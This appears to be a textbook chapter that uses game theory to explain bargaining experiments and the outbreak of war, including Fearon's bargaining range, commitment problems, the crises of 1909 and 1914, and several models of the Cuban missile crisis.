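An earlier version of the study (1998) separates fairness from failure to look ahead. Subjects who knew they were bargaining with a computer program that played the subgame-perfect strategy still offered it $1.84, although they had no reason to be fair to it. After instruction in backward induction, they offered $1.22. Replacing a person with the program lowered offers by 27 cents, and the instruction lowered them by another 62 cents, so most of the departure from the equilibrium came from failing to compute it.

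The subjects learned backward induction quickly, but when trained and untrained players met, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. A trained player who expects an untrained one to refuse a low offer has good reason to offer more.

### Limited foresight

*High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) studies more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*. In one part of the show, three contestants take turns to spin a wheel once or twice, and the highest total that doesn't exceed a dollar wins. Everyone sees the earlier spins, so this is a game of perfect information with chance moves. Contestants systematically departed from the backward-induction solution, and many behaved as though they had to beat only the next contestant.

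The effect of this mistake can be calculated for a simplified wheel on which every amount from zero to a dollar is equally likely. A first contestant who stops with a total of x dollars beats one later contestant with probability x², so someone who thinks only of the next contestant should stop at about 53 cents or more. With two contestants still to come, the chance of beating both is x⁴ for totals in this range, and the right threshold is about 65 cents. A short-sighted contestant with 60 cents therefore stops and wins about 13% of the time, when spinning again would win about 18% of the time.

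The stakes on the show were high, so money alone doesn't make people reason through to the end of the game. But contestants' choices improved over the decades, which Klein Teeselink and colleagues see as a sign of learning.

*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) counts the steps of reasoning that the centipede game requires. With no reasoning, each player aims for the ending with its own highest payoff. With one step, it replies to the other's simple plan, and so on. In the six-move game, the players need five steps to reach the subgame-perfect solution. With two steps, the first player would still plan to continue until its third turn. By the same count, the three-move demand game needs two steps and the two-level escalation game needs three, so most crisis models are much less demanding than the centipede game. But untrained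 people in the bargaining experiment failed to look even two rounds ahead.

How players make their plans is another source of error. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had the same people play six centipede games in three ways: deciding move by move, choosing in advance for every decision point, or naming only the point at which they would stop. Standard theory treats these as equivalent, but people let all six games run longer when they only had to name a stopping point. The results of deciding move by move and giving a full plan differed significantly in only one game.

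One explanation starts from the simplest opponent a player might imagine, one who chooses at random. An opponent who chooses randomly at each move stops at the first opportunity half the time. The same is true of one who chooses randomly among full plans, since three turns allow eight plans and half of them begin by stopping. But those plans contain only four distinct stopping points, counting "never", and an opponent who chooses randomly among these stops at once only a quarter of the time. Players who expect this last kind of opponent, and players who expect others to expect it, therefore find it worthwhile to continue longer.

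### From subjects to governments

These experiments support backward induction most strongly when the tree is short, the players have practice or instruction, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In Race to 100, that support weakens quickly as the tree gets longer. Crisis models usually have short trees, but it is harder to judge whether governments have enough practice or instruction. They have staffs who can draw trees, and instruction worked in the 1998 experiment, but a crisis rarely allows the ten rounds of practice that made students stop sooner.

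Crises are also not purely competitive. Both sides lose from war, so a government has to ask what its opponent will do as well as what it should do. Experiments with trained and untrained bargainers suggest that even a government that has solved the tree may be right not to follow the solution.

Failing to reason backward makes both players richer in the centipede game, but it can leave both worse off in a crisis. In the two-level escalation game, a hard/soft defender facing a hard challenger does best to concede and get 50. If it considers only the limited conflict, where its payoff is 60, it fights. The challenger then escalates and the defender gives way, which leaves the defender with 20 and the challenger with 45, less than the 60 the challenger had before making its demand.

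A defender's limited foresight can prevent a crisis or start one, depending on whether the challenger knows about it. A challenger that knows makes no demand, so the mistake protects the defender, as cutting off its own retreat would. A challenger that expects the defender to reason backward makes the demand and ends up in a conflict that backward induction rules out.

Laboratory subjects also know the game tree, because the experimenter tells them who moves, when the game ends and the payoffs at every ending. A government has to guess all of this and may have a different tree in mind from its opponent's. Subjects' errors occur in a game they know, so they probably understate how often governments depart from the modeller's solution. However, no experiment has had stakes like those of a nuclear crisis, or given players days to consult advisers before each move.

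## What it takes for a crisis model to end in war

Players who know each other's payoffs and reason backward rarely fight in the models we have solved. The demand game ends in war only if the challenger prefers war to the status quo and the defender prefers war to giving way. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that even these preferences don't explain a war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on terms that reflect the war's likely outcome. A model that ends in war therefore has to include something that prevents such an agreement.

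### The bargaining range

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. In a war, the challenger would win all of it with probability 0.6, and each side would bear a cost of 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the challenger and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the defender. Any peaceful division that gives the challenger between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If the challenger wins with probability p and war costs the challenger c_A and the defender c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, so its width is the total cost of the war.

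In Fearon's simplest game, the challenger takes a share x of the territory, and the defender then accepts this or goes to war. The defender gets 1 − x if it accepts and 0.3 if it fights, so it accepts any share up to 0.7, and the challenger takes 0.7. (This assumes that an indifferent defender accepts. If it fought, the challenger would want the largest share below 0.7, and there isn't one.) If the defender made the only offer, it would leave the challenger 0.5. The order of moves determines who gains from avoiding war, but both versions end peacefully.

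The demand game with war payoffs of 2 and −5 ended in war, but the defender in that game could concede only everything or nothing. Suppose the challenger could also demand part of what it wants, worth 3 to the challenger and −3 to the defender. The defender would concede, and both sides would do better than in the war. The war in the original game therefore depends on the tree leaving out this partial demand.

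The bargaining range exists if neither government enjoys gambling and they can divide whatever is at stake. Some prizes look indivisible, such as the Spanish throne, which was the immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon points out that states can often get around this with payments, concessions on other issues or even lotteries, which Mafia bosses have used to share out construction contracts. A lottery that gave the challenger the whole territory with probability 0.6 would have the same odds as the war without its costs. When governments can't do such things, he thinks the reason is usually domestic politics.

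Fearon also sets aside leaders who profit from a war while others suffer for it, who can easily eliminate the bargaining range. If the challenger's leader would personally gain 0.3 from fighting, on top of the expected winnings, he would want at least 0.9 to stay at peace, but the defender would concede at most 0.7.

### Not knowing the other side's costs

Now suppose that the challenger doesn't know the defender's costs of war. A determined defender has costs of 0.1, as before. A reluctant one has costs of 0.3 and would let the challenger take up to 0.9. The challenger can safely take 0.7, or it can take 0.9 and face a war if the defender is determined. If r is the probability that the defender is reluctant, taking 0.9 has an expected payoff of 0.9r + 0.5(1 − r), which is more than 0.7 when r is above one half. At r = 0.7, the expected payoff is 0.78, so the challenger takes 0.9 and there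 is a 30% chance of war.

Uncertainty about costs is enough for the model to end in war, even though the two sides agree completely about who would win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that states that agree on their relative strength are very unlikely to fight.

The challenger can't solve the problem by asking. A reluctant defender would get 0.1 if it admitted its reluctance and could get 0.3 if it claimed to be determined. Both kinds of defender therefore claim to be determined, and the challenger learns nothing. Fearon proves that announcements change neither the challenger's demand nor the risk of war if they don't directly affect payoffs and the challenger doesn't randomize. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already told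 his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A state's announcement that it will fight is more convincing if it comes with a step that a reluctant state wouldn't take. Governments can mobilise troops, sign alliances, or stake their reputation with their own voters. But the steps that best distinguish determined states from reluctant ones often create a danger of war, because determined states fear that danger less. A state may therefore risk war to show that it is willing to fight.

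### Why backward induction stops working

To put private payoffs in a tree, we add Harsanyi's opening chance move. In the demand game, it makes the challenger hard with probability p and soft with probability 1 − p, and only the challenger sees the result. We can still solve the last decision, where the hard challenger attacks and the soft one backs down. But we can't solve the defender's earlier decision the same way, because a defender that has received a demand is at one of two decision points and can't tell which. Resisting is worth −15 against the hard challenger and 10 against the soft one.

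When the defender can't tell which of two kinds of challenger has made a demand, its best reply depends on how likely it is to be facing each kind. That depends on how often each kind makes demands, and the challenger makes that earlier decision by predicting the defender's reply. Because each decision depends on the other, we can't solve the game by backward induction. Subgame perfection doesn't help either, because no subgame begins at either of the defender's two decision points when they share an information set.

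Game theorists deal with this by adding beliefs to the solution. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player has a strategy and a probability for each situation it might be in. The strategy must be the best one given those probabilities, and the probabilities must follow from everyone's strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Because strategies and beliefs depend on each other, we look for them together instead of working through the tree in one pass.

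As we found earlier, the defender resists if a demand leaves it thinking the challenger is less than 80% likely to be hard. Slantchev solves the game for every value of p. As with the bold and cautious challengers in the three-step crisis, hard challengers can't be the only ones to make demands, because soft ones would copy them. If p is above 80%, both kinds make a demand and the defender gives way. If p is below 80%, hard challengers always make a demand, soft ones bluff with probability p / (4(1 − p)), and the defender resists half the time.

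These numbers keep each other in place. The bluffing rate brings the defender's estimate to exactly 80% after a demand, so it doesn't mind whether it resists or gives way. A soft challenger that faces resistance half the time expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0 from a bluff, the same as from staying quiet. The outcomes are:

| Probability that the challenger is hard | Status quo | Defender gives way | Challenger backs down | War |
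|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| 60% | 25% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 30% |
| 79% | 1% | 49% | 10% | 40% |
| 81% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

War is now possible even though the defender and both kinds of challenger prefer the status quo to it. The risk of war rises with the defender's pessimism to almost 40%, then drops to zero, because a defender that is pessimistic enough never resists. Lowering the defender's pessimism from 81% to 79% replaces a guaranteed concession with a large risk of war.

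*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) finds that more accurate information raises the probability of peace between parties that risk disaster by holding out. If the two parties start out alike, a small improvement in one party's information helps about half as much as improving both. Higher stakes make peace less likely, since a party with more to gain persists longer. Powell found earlier that clearing up misperceptions can make a crisis less stable, which suggests that the benefit of information depends on the details of the model.

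### When both sides expect to win

Governments also disagree about who would win. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Such a disagreement can remove the bargaining range. If the challenger thinks it would win with probability 0.6 and the defender thinks its own probability is 0.7, the challenger wants at least 0.5 of the territory and the defender at least 0.6, which add up to more than the whole.

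Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't have used this advantage to persuade the Russians to compromise, because they had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) argues that shared optimism can't cause a war between fully rational states if war happens only when both choose to fight. In its dice example, two players each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to a contest, the higher number wins 1, the lower loses 1, and each player pays a small fee. A player who thinks only about his own die accepts with a 4, 5 or 6. But if the other player accepts only with 4 or more, a 4 can't win, so it is better to accept only with a 5 or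 6. By the same argument, a 5 isn't good enough either. Two players who both hold a 6 would tie and still pay the fee, so nobody accepts. In the same way, a government whose opponent is ready to fight should suspect that the opponent has private reasons to expect to win.

The argument doesn't cover crises in which one side can start a war alone, as the challenger can at the end of the demand game. War can occur in equilibrium in these crises. But Fey and Ramsay report that war must sometimes occur when only one side is optimistic, so optimism on both sides isn't what makes war possible.

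Real governments probably don't reason like the dice players. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning a war because an opponent refused to back down, although they often revised their opinion of the opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that limits on leaders' reasoning may therefore explain disagreements about military strength better than secret information does.

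### Submission in 1909, war in 1914

The two-level escalation game never ends in fighting when the players know each other's types, but it can when they don't. Zagare uses the version with unknown types to compare two crises with almost the same participants. In both, Austria-Hungary is the challenger, Russia is the defender, and the immediate issue is how far Austria-Hungary can go in the Balkans.

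In October 1908, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, which it had administered for 30 years. Serbia wanted compensation and Russia supported it. But Russia was still recovering from its defeat by Japan, and its ally France stayed out of the dispute. The Russian foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, had also secretly agreed to the annexation in return for help with Russian access to the Turkish Straits, and his Austrian counterpart had documents showing it. When Germany demanded a plain yes or no, Russia accepted the annexation. In the game's terms, Russia was soft/soft and believed Austria-Hungary was hard.

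By July 1914, Russia had rearmed and had firm French support. After Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum on 23 July, Russian ministers decided in principle to mobilise part of their forces, and to do more if necessary. They ordered the partial mobilisation on 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. The order surprised Vienna and Berlin, which had expected Russia only to protest. The German government concluded that Russia would probably fight a general war too, and urged Vienna to negotiate. The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, still thought he could keep Russia talking while the army defeated Serbia, so he pressed on. Russia then completed its mobilisation. Zagare therefore treats Russia as hard/hard.

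We can see how uncertainty produces these endings by adding some invented beliefs to the payoffs from the earlier table. Suppose Russia thinks there is a 90% chance that Austria-Hungary is hard, and Austria-Hungary thinks there is a 4% chance that Russia is hard/hard, a 16% chance that it is hard/soft, and an 80% chance that it is soft at the limited level.

After a limited response, a hard challenger gets 40 by stopping. If it escalates, it gets 25 against a hard/hard defender and 45 against a hard/soft one, so it escalates if it thinks the chance of a hard/hard defender is below 25%. If every defender that was hard at the limited level responded, that chance would be 0.04 / 0.20 = 20%. Hard challengers would then always escalate, and the defenders would wish they had conceded. In equilibrium, hard/soft defenders respond only three times in four, which raises the chance to exactly 25%, and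 hard challengers escalate 28% of the time. The crisis then ends as follows:

| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| Defender concedes at once | 84% |
| Limited conflict | 12% |
| Challenger escalates and wins | 3% |
| All-out conflict | 1% |

In this equilibrium, the challenger makes a demand that will probably succeed. When the defender unexpectedly responds, the challenger guesses that the defender will go no further, and the guess is sometimes wrong. Zagare explains 1914 this way. The uncertainty is essential because a defender known to be hard/hard deters every challenger.

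The same beliefs also support an equilibrium in which every defender concedes, expecting the challenger to take a limited response for a bluff and escalate. Zagare assigns the Bosnian crisis to this equilibrium. He acknowledges that a concession is also the most likely ending in the equilibrium he uses for 1914, but he prefers this one for the Bosnian crisis because it is simpler and leaves no chance that Russia would resist. Since a soft/soft defender concedes in both, the change in Russia's type mostly explains why the two crises ended differently.

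A small change in beliefs can also keep a conflict limited. If Austria-Hungary had thought that hard/hard and hard/soft defenders were each 10% likely, both kinds would have responded, and after a response the chance that the defender was hard/hard would have been 50%. A hard challenger would then have stopped. Kilgour and Zagare see this pattern at Fashoda in 1898, when France gave up its attempt to control the upper Nile after Britain unexpectedly resisted. Zagare also sees it in the Cuban missile crisis.

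The account of 1914 has two weak points. First, the model makes the actual ending very unlikely. A challenger with these payoffs makes a demand only if the chance of a response is below two-thirds. In this equilibrium it escalates after a quarter of responses, and a quarter of the responding defenders are hard/hard, so the probability of all-out conflict can't exceed 2/3 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 4%. The model can show how rational states might have stumbled into the war, but it gives little reason to have expected one. Second, Berlin and Vienna drew opposite conclusions from the same Russian mobilisation. In the model, players with the same information have the same beliefs, so the split between the allies needs some other explanation.

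### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two states can go to war even without any uncertainty if one of them is gaining power. Suppose they dispute a territory that yields 1 every year, and they value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so the total is worth 10. A war costs each side 1 and settles ownership for good. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.3, but from next year on it would win with probability 0.6. Every year, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts or fights.

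War today is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to the rising state and 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the declining one. If the rising state took 0.3 of the income every year, they would get 3 and 7, so both would prefer that to war. But next year the declining state's payoff from war falls to 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, and the rising state can then demand 0.7 every year without being attacked. Even if the rising state gave up all of this year's income, the declining state would get only 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 from peace. That is less than the 6 it would get from war today, so it attacks now.

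This is a commitment problem. The rising state would like to promise restraint, but it would break the promise once it was stronger. Backward induction rejects empty promises just as it rejects empty threats. In Fearon's general version, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the yearly discount factor (0.9 here), and c is the declining state's cost of war. The left side is 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24 in the example and the right side is only 0.01. Speed matters a great deal. If the same rise from 0.3 to 0.6 took six years, with increases of between four and seven percentage points a year, the rising state could prevent the attack by giving up most of the income while it waited.

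The declining state in this model fears the terms it would have to accept in a future peace, not a future attack. Fearon thinks this describes Germany's attitude to Russian rearmament before 1914, although he doubts that the fear caused the war by itself. The fear made Berlin more willing to run the risk that Russia would fight.

Territory can cause the same problem when owning it makes a state stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

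An advantage in striking first can also make a bargain unenforceable. In the original example with a territory worth 1, suppose the challenger would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if the defender did. The challenger will then refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.65, and the defender only if the challenger gets at most 0.55. Both would still prefer many divisions to a war in which they attacked at the same time, but under any division at least one would want to attack by surprise. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks they more often narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

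States may also keep the peace inefficiently. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to a bargaining game with shifting power. In some cases the game has no efficient peaceful equilibrium, but keeping the barriers in place lets the states avoid a preventive war that would leave them worse off.

### War without a last move

In 2003, Slantchev showed that states can fight even if they know everything about each other and their power doesn't change. In his model, states bargain while they fight, and there is no fixed last round. The idea also appears in a simpler game, adapted from one that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory worth 1. After each refusal, they fight for a round before the next proposal, which lowers each side's payoff by 0.1.

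When the number of rounds is fixed and both sides get nothing if the last offer is refused, backward induction always gives an immediate settlement without fighting. For example, the two sides might be dividing a prize worth 1, with each refusal lowering the refuser's payoff by 0.1. The last proposer can keep everything. The proposer before it has to offer 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and keeps 0.1. The one before that can keep everything, because refusing would leave the other side with 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The first proposer therefore gets 1 if the number of rounds is odd and 0.1 if it is even.

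Without a last round, the first proposer can get any share from 0.1 to 1 in an equilibrium with an immediate settlement. Each side accepts because it expects another round to improve its terms only slightly, and the fighting would cancel that gain. This range of peaceful equilibria makes fighting possible.

Suppose both sides expect the challenger to start by demanding everything and the defender to refuse. They then fight for one round, the defender proposes an equal split, and the challenger accepts. Each gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The challenger would do better if the defender accepted an equal split at the start. But both sides also expect that if the challenger offers a compromise early, play will switch to the equilibrium that is worst for the challenger, in which the defender can get 0.9 by refusing. The defender would therefore reject an early offer of half, and the most the challenger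 could get by compromising is 0.1. So the challenger demands everything, and they fight. Similar expectations can sustain three rounds of fighting, which leave each side with only 0.2.

In Slantchev's article, too, the threat of reverting to a much worse settlement keeps the states fighting. Jean-Pierre and Catherine Langlois found in 2005 that deterrence can fail in a similar way, so that a fully informed challenger and defender go to war.

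These results show that private information and shifting power aren't logically necessary for war between rational states. The results are harder to use as explanations of war, because the same game has peaceful equilibria that both sides prefer, and governments that could talk would have good reason to switch to one of them. The mechanism is most plausible where leaders refuse to open negotiations because they are sure the enemy would treat an offer as weakness and raise its demands.

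### Choosing beliefs to fit the outcome

Critics object that models with beliefs can explain anything, since the modeller can pick whatever beliefs lead to the observed ending. This is a serious worry in the demand game, which also has an equilibrium in which no challenger ever makes a demand, because the defender would conclude from a demand that the challenger was soft, and resist. Bayes' rule can't rule this out, because demands never occur in this equilibrium. The equilibrium exists even if the defender starts out 95% sure that the challenger is hard. Slantchev calls this "threatening with beliefs" and dismisses it, arguing that a hard challenger would be more likely than a soft one to make an unexpected demand.

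In the two-level game, Kilgour and Zagare find between two and six equilibria for any combination of initial beliefs. They could have used a stricter definition of equilibrium to eliminate some, but chose to keep the ambiguity.

Zagare replies that, as well as accounting for the outcome, beliefs must make every observed move sensible, be updated by Bayes' rule, and match what historians know about the leaders' thinking. He discards a family of equilibria because they require a defender to respond to a demand by concluding that the challenger is probably soft. His explanation of 1914 requires the Austro-Hungarian government to have expected no resistance and, after Russia's partial mobilisation, to have still doubted that Russia would go further. Historians have found evidence of both beliefs. Evidence that Vienna had expected a general war all along would count against his explanation.

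A related objection is that secrecy and the lack of an enforcer are always present in international politics, so they can't explain why war breaks out in one year rather than another. Fearon accepts this, but replies that the explanation has to come from things that vary, such as the speed of a power shift or the costs of war, and that the models show how those things matter.

The reply is strongest for beliefs that leaders held and recorded, and weakest for beliefs about moves nobody made. The explanation of the Bosnian crisis works only if Russia expected Austria-Hungary to treat a limited Russian response as a bluff. Russia never responded in this way, so we can't observe how Vienna would have interpreted it. The best available evidence is what Russian officials wrote at the time about the reaction they expected.

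## Explaining one crisis: Cuba, 1962

Game theorists have modelled the Cuban missile crisis many times, and the evidence for checking their models is unusually good. Kennedy secretly recorded meetings with his advisers, and Soviet documents became available after the Cold War.

Dixit and colleagues summarise the events. In the summer and autumn of 1962, the Soviet Union secretly began to install about 40 nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach Washington and most other large American cities. It had very few missiles at home that could reach the United States. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 and 15 October. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and secretly debated his options for six days with a group of advisers later known as ExComm. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

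On 26 October, Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly offered the promise and secretly offered to remove the missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev announced the Soviet withdrawal on 28 October.

A full explanation has to answer three questions:

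- Why did the Soviet Union send the missiles?
- Why did Kennedy choose a blockade over bombing the missile sites or invading?
- Why did the crisis end in a bargain?

Deterrence theorists have often neglected the second question. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces this to the Cold War, when their analysis stopped at the failure of deterrence.

The third question assumes that the ending was a compromise. Most historians now think it was, but the United States already wanted to replace its obsolete missiles in Turkey. Someone who considers their removal a minor concession could still call the ending an American victory, and would judge some of the models more favourably.

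### A simple threat

The simplest explanation is that Kennedy's threat worked. The University of Georgia's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a set of lecture slides, models this as a game tree. (The American payoff comes first throughout this section, except in Zagare's game, where the Soviet Union is the challenger.) Without a threat, the missiles stay, and the payoffs are −2, 2. After a threat, the United States gets 1 if the Soviet Union withdraws the missiles and −10 if it defies the threat. Soviet "softies" get −4 by withdrawing and −8 by defying, so they withdraw. For "hardliners" these two payoffs are reversed, so they defy. If p is the probability that the Soviets are hardliners, the expected American payoff from a threat is (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p, which is better than −2 when p is below 3/11, or about 27%.

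In this tree, a threat leads to war only if the Soviet leaders are hardliners, so p, the probability that they are, is also the risk of war from a threat. Kennedy reportedly put that risk between one in three and even, and at those odds his best choice in the tree is to accept the missiles. He did not accept them, but because the payoffs are invented, this mismatch is only weak evidence against the model.

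The tree also does not easily explain why the Soviet Union sent the missiles. If not sending them was worth 0 to the Soviet Union, softies who expected a threat would not have sent them, since they would get −4. Dixit and colleagues raise this objection to any explanation based on a simple threat. They conclude that the Soviet leaders must have thought the United States might accept the missiles, as the Soviet Union had accepted the American ones in Turkey.

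### A contest in risk-taking

In 1966, Schelling described the crisis as a "competition in risk-taking". In his account, the blockade could not lead directly to general war, but it created a danger of clashes that neither government wanted, and Kennedy prevailed because he handled that danger better. Schelling used Cuba to illustrate tactics and never fully explained the crisis, so later writers have pieced together an explanation from several passages.

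The White House recordings don't fit the brinkmanship model well. The historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded from the transcripts that nobody in the room wanted to win by repeatedly showing more resolve than the Soviet Union. Michael Dobbs, who wrote a history of the crisis, found that Kennedy was sceptical about "red lines" and saw the blockade as a way to gain time for a settlement. Powell's reply that leaders can hate risk and still take it answers part of this objection, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union put its forces on full alert by 26 October without telling the Americans. A government that wanted to frighten its opponent with the risk of war would have made the alert known.

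Zagare also objects on theoretical grounds that a crisis in Powell's model of such contests can end only in victory for one side or in disaster, not in compromise. This counts against Powell's game more than against Schelling's idea, because the prize in the game is indivisible, whereas in a real crisis a shared fear of accidents could push both sides towards a compromise.

### Thirteen days of Chicken

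Dixit and colleagues defend the account of the crisis as a contest in risk-taking and build a numerical model of it. In their model, each side chooses on each of the 13 days from 16 to 28 October whether to concede or defy. If only one concedes, it loses 1 and the other wins 1, and if both concede, both get 0. If neither does, disaster follows with a probability that rises every day and reaches 100% on 28 October, because the American plans to attack would then have gone ahead. Each side's loss from disaster is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only that side knows how large its loss would be.

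The sides with the most to lose concede first, so each day has a threshold, and a side concedes if its loss from disaster is above it. To find the thresholds, we start from the last day. Anyone still defying then has a loss below 1.416, the threshold for 27 October. The threshold for 28 October is 1.19, so the opponent concedes with probability (1.416 − 1.19) / 1.416 = 16%. For a side exactly at the threshold, conceding is worth 0.84 × (−1) = −0.84, and defying is worth 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 1.19 = −0.84, so it is indifferent. Similar equations link each earlier day to the next. Here are some of the results:

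| Date | Assumed risk if neither concedes | Threshold | Chance that each side concedes | Chance of disaster that day, if the crisis lasts that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | 1% | 9.85 | 1.5% | 1% |
| 22 October | 10% | 4.33 | 14% | 7% |
| 24 October | 20% | 2.89 | 18% | 13% |
| 26 October | 50% | 1.80 | 23% | 30% |
| 27 October | 75% | 1.42 | 21% | 46% |
| 28 October | 100% | 1.19 | 16% | 71% |

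The daily risks are informed guesses. On 27 October, a local Soviet commander shot down an American spy plane, going beyond what Moscow intended. That day, American ships also challenged a Soviet submarine, whose officers considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the crisis as a junior adviser, at the time put the risk of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He later decided that senior officials' much higher estimates were correct, because he hadn't known how far they were losing control.

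Dixit and colleagues calculate a 58% total risk of disaster, much higher than their own thresholds imply. A disaster can happen only while neither side has conceded, and the chance that both are still defying at the end of 22 October is 0.433² = 19%. The risk after that day therefore cannot exceed 19%. Adding up the risk day by day gives a total of about 16%. The published figure seems to leave out most of the earlier concessions.

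The peaceful ending is also some evidence that the model's guesses for the daily risks are too high, although the world may just have been lucky. If neither side conceded before 28 October, the chance of getting that far without a disaster was only 4% under the model. With daily risks a tenth as large, it would have been 79%.

The estimated chance of avoiding disaster depends on when we think the Soviet Union conceded. On 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, decided not to let the crisis lead to war. If that counts as conceding, the two sides ran only the risks of the first six days, and the chance of avoiding disaster was 77%. But during those six days the Soviet leaders didn't know that the Americans had found the missiles, so they could hardly have been defying them.

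The model does well on the first question. Khrushchev thought Kennedy was weak after their meeting in Vienna in 1961 and the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs, so he could expect an early concession. The model also makes some sense of the blockade, as a small step that created a risk without starting a war. It does poorly on the bargain. Its closest outcome to a compromise is both sides conceding on the same day, which has a probability of 0.16² = 2.6% on the last day.

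### Compromise in Chicken

In 1971, Nigel Howard tried to explain why a game that resembles Chicken ended in compromise. He supposed that each side could predict the other's plan. The Soviet Union can then make its choice depend on the American one, which gives it four plans. The United States can choose a reply to each of these, which gives it 2⁴ = 16 plans. Compromise is stable if the Soviet Union plans to withdraw only if it expects a blockade, and the United States plans to blockade if the Soviet Union has that plan and to strike if it has any other.

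Harsanyi objected that the American plan is irrational. If the Soviet Union is determined to keep its missiles regardless of what the United States does, a strike leads to war, the worst outcome in Chicken, while a blockade leads to the second worst. Replacing the strike with a blockade in this one case is never worse for the United States and sometimes better, so a rational United States would do so, and the Soviet Union would keep its missiles. Howard replied that only a "sucker" would give in before bargaining had begun. That may be good advice, but his compromise still depends on a threat to strike that a rational United States would not carry out.

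Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel considered a larger set of 12 outcomes, in which the United States could also do nothing and the Soviet Union could escalate. Their analysis starts with the missiles in place and no American action. The United States improves its position most by imposing a blockade, and the Soviet Union then does best by withdrawing the missiles. This explains the blockade, but the analysis ends with it still in force, whereas Kennedy lifted it.

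The method stops too early because each player looks only one move and one countermove ahead. The United States would like to lift the blockade but expects the Soviet Union to respond by bringing the missiles back. If it looked one step further, it would see that the Soviet Union would have no reason to bring them back, because the United States would impose another blockade.

### Brams's theory of moves

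Brams (2001), in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, lets the players look further ahead and also changes the rankings. In Chicken, the United States likes an air strike best if the Soviet Union withdraws and least if it doesn't. Brams thinks Kennedy's advisers saw it the other way round. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, said that the United States would remove the bases if the Soviet Union didn't, but also that an immediate attack would be "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". The rankings, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), are:

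| | Soviet Union withdraws | Soviet Union keeps the missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **United States blockades** | 3, 3 (compromise) | 1, 4 (Soviet victory) |
| **United States strikes** | 2, 2 ("dishonourable" strike) | 4, 1 ("honourable" strike) |

This game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because at every outcome one side would gain by switching its strategy. The Soviet Union would leave the compromise to keep its missiles, the United States would then strike, the Soviet Union would withdraw, and the United States would return to the blockade.

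In the theory of moves, play starts in one of the four cells. Either side can switch its choice, the other can respond, and they alternate until one declines to move. Only the final cell determines the payoffs. A player doesn't make the first move if it would end up worse off or back where it started.

Suppose play is at the compromise and the Soviet Union considers putting its missiles back. We can solve the sequence from its last position, at the top of the table:

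| Position | Who chooses | Rank if it stops | Rank if it moves on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, missiles withdrawn | United States | 2 | 3 | Return to the blockade |
| Strike, missiles kept | Soviet Union | 1 | 3 | Withdraw |
| Blockade, missiles kept | United States | 1 | 3 | Strike |
| Compromise | Soviet Union | 3 | 3 | Stay |

If the Soviet Union left the compromise, play would eventually return to it, so the Soviet Union has no reason to leave. The United States has no reason to leave either, because if it launched a strike, the Soviet Union would make no further move and the United States would get 2 instead of 3. The compromise is therefore what Brams calls a nonmyopic equilibrium, and it is the only one in this game.

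That explains why the compromise lasted. To explain how the two sides reached it, we start from 22 October, when the blockade had been announced and the missiles were in Cuba. If the United States moves first, it strikes, the Soviet Union withdraws, and play stops at 2, 2. The United States doesn't return to the blockade because the Soviet Union would then put its missiles back. If the Soviet Union moves first, it withdraws, and play stops at the compromise. It would rather keep the missiles in Cuba, but it knows that the United States would then strike and leave it with 2. The United States is happy to let it move first.

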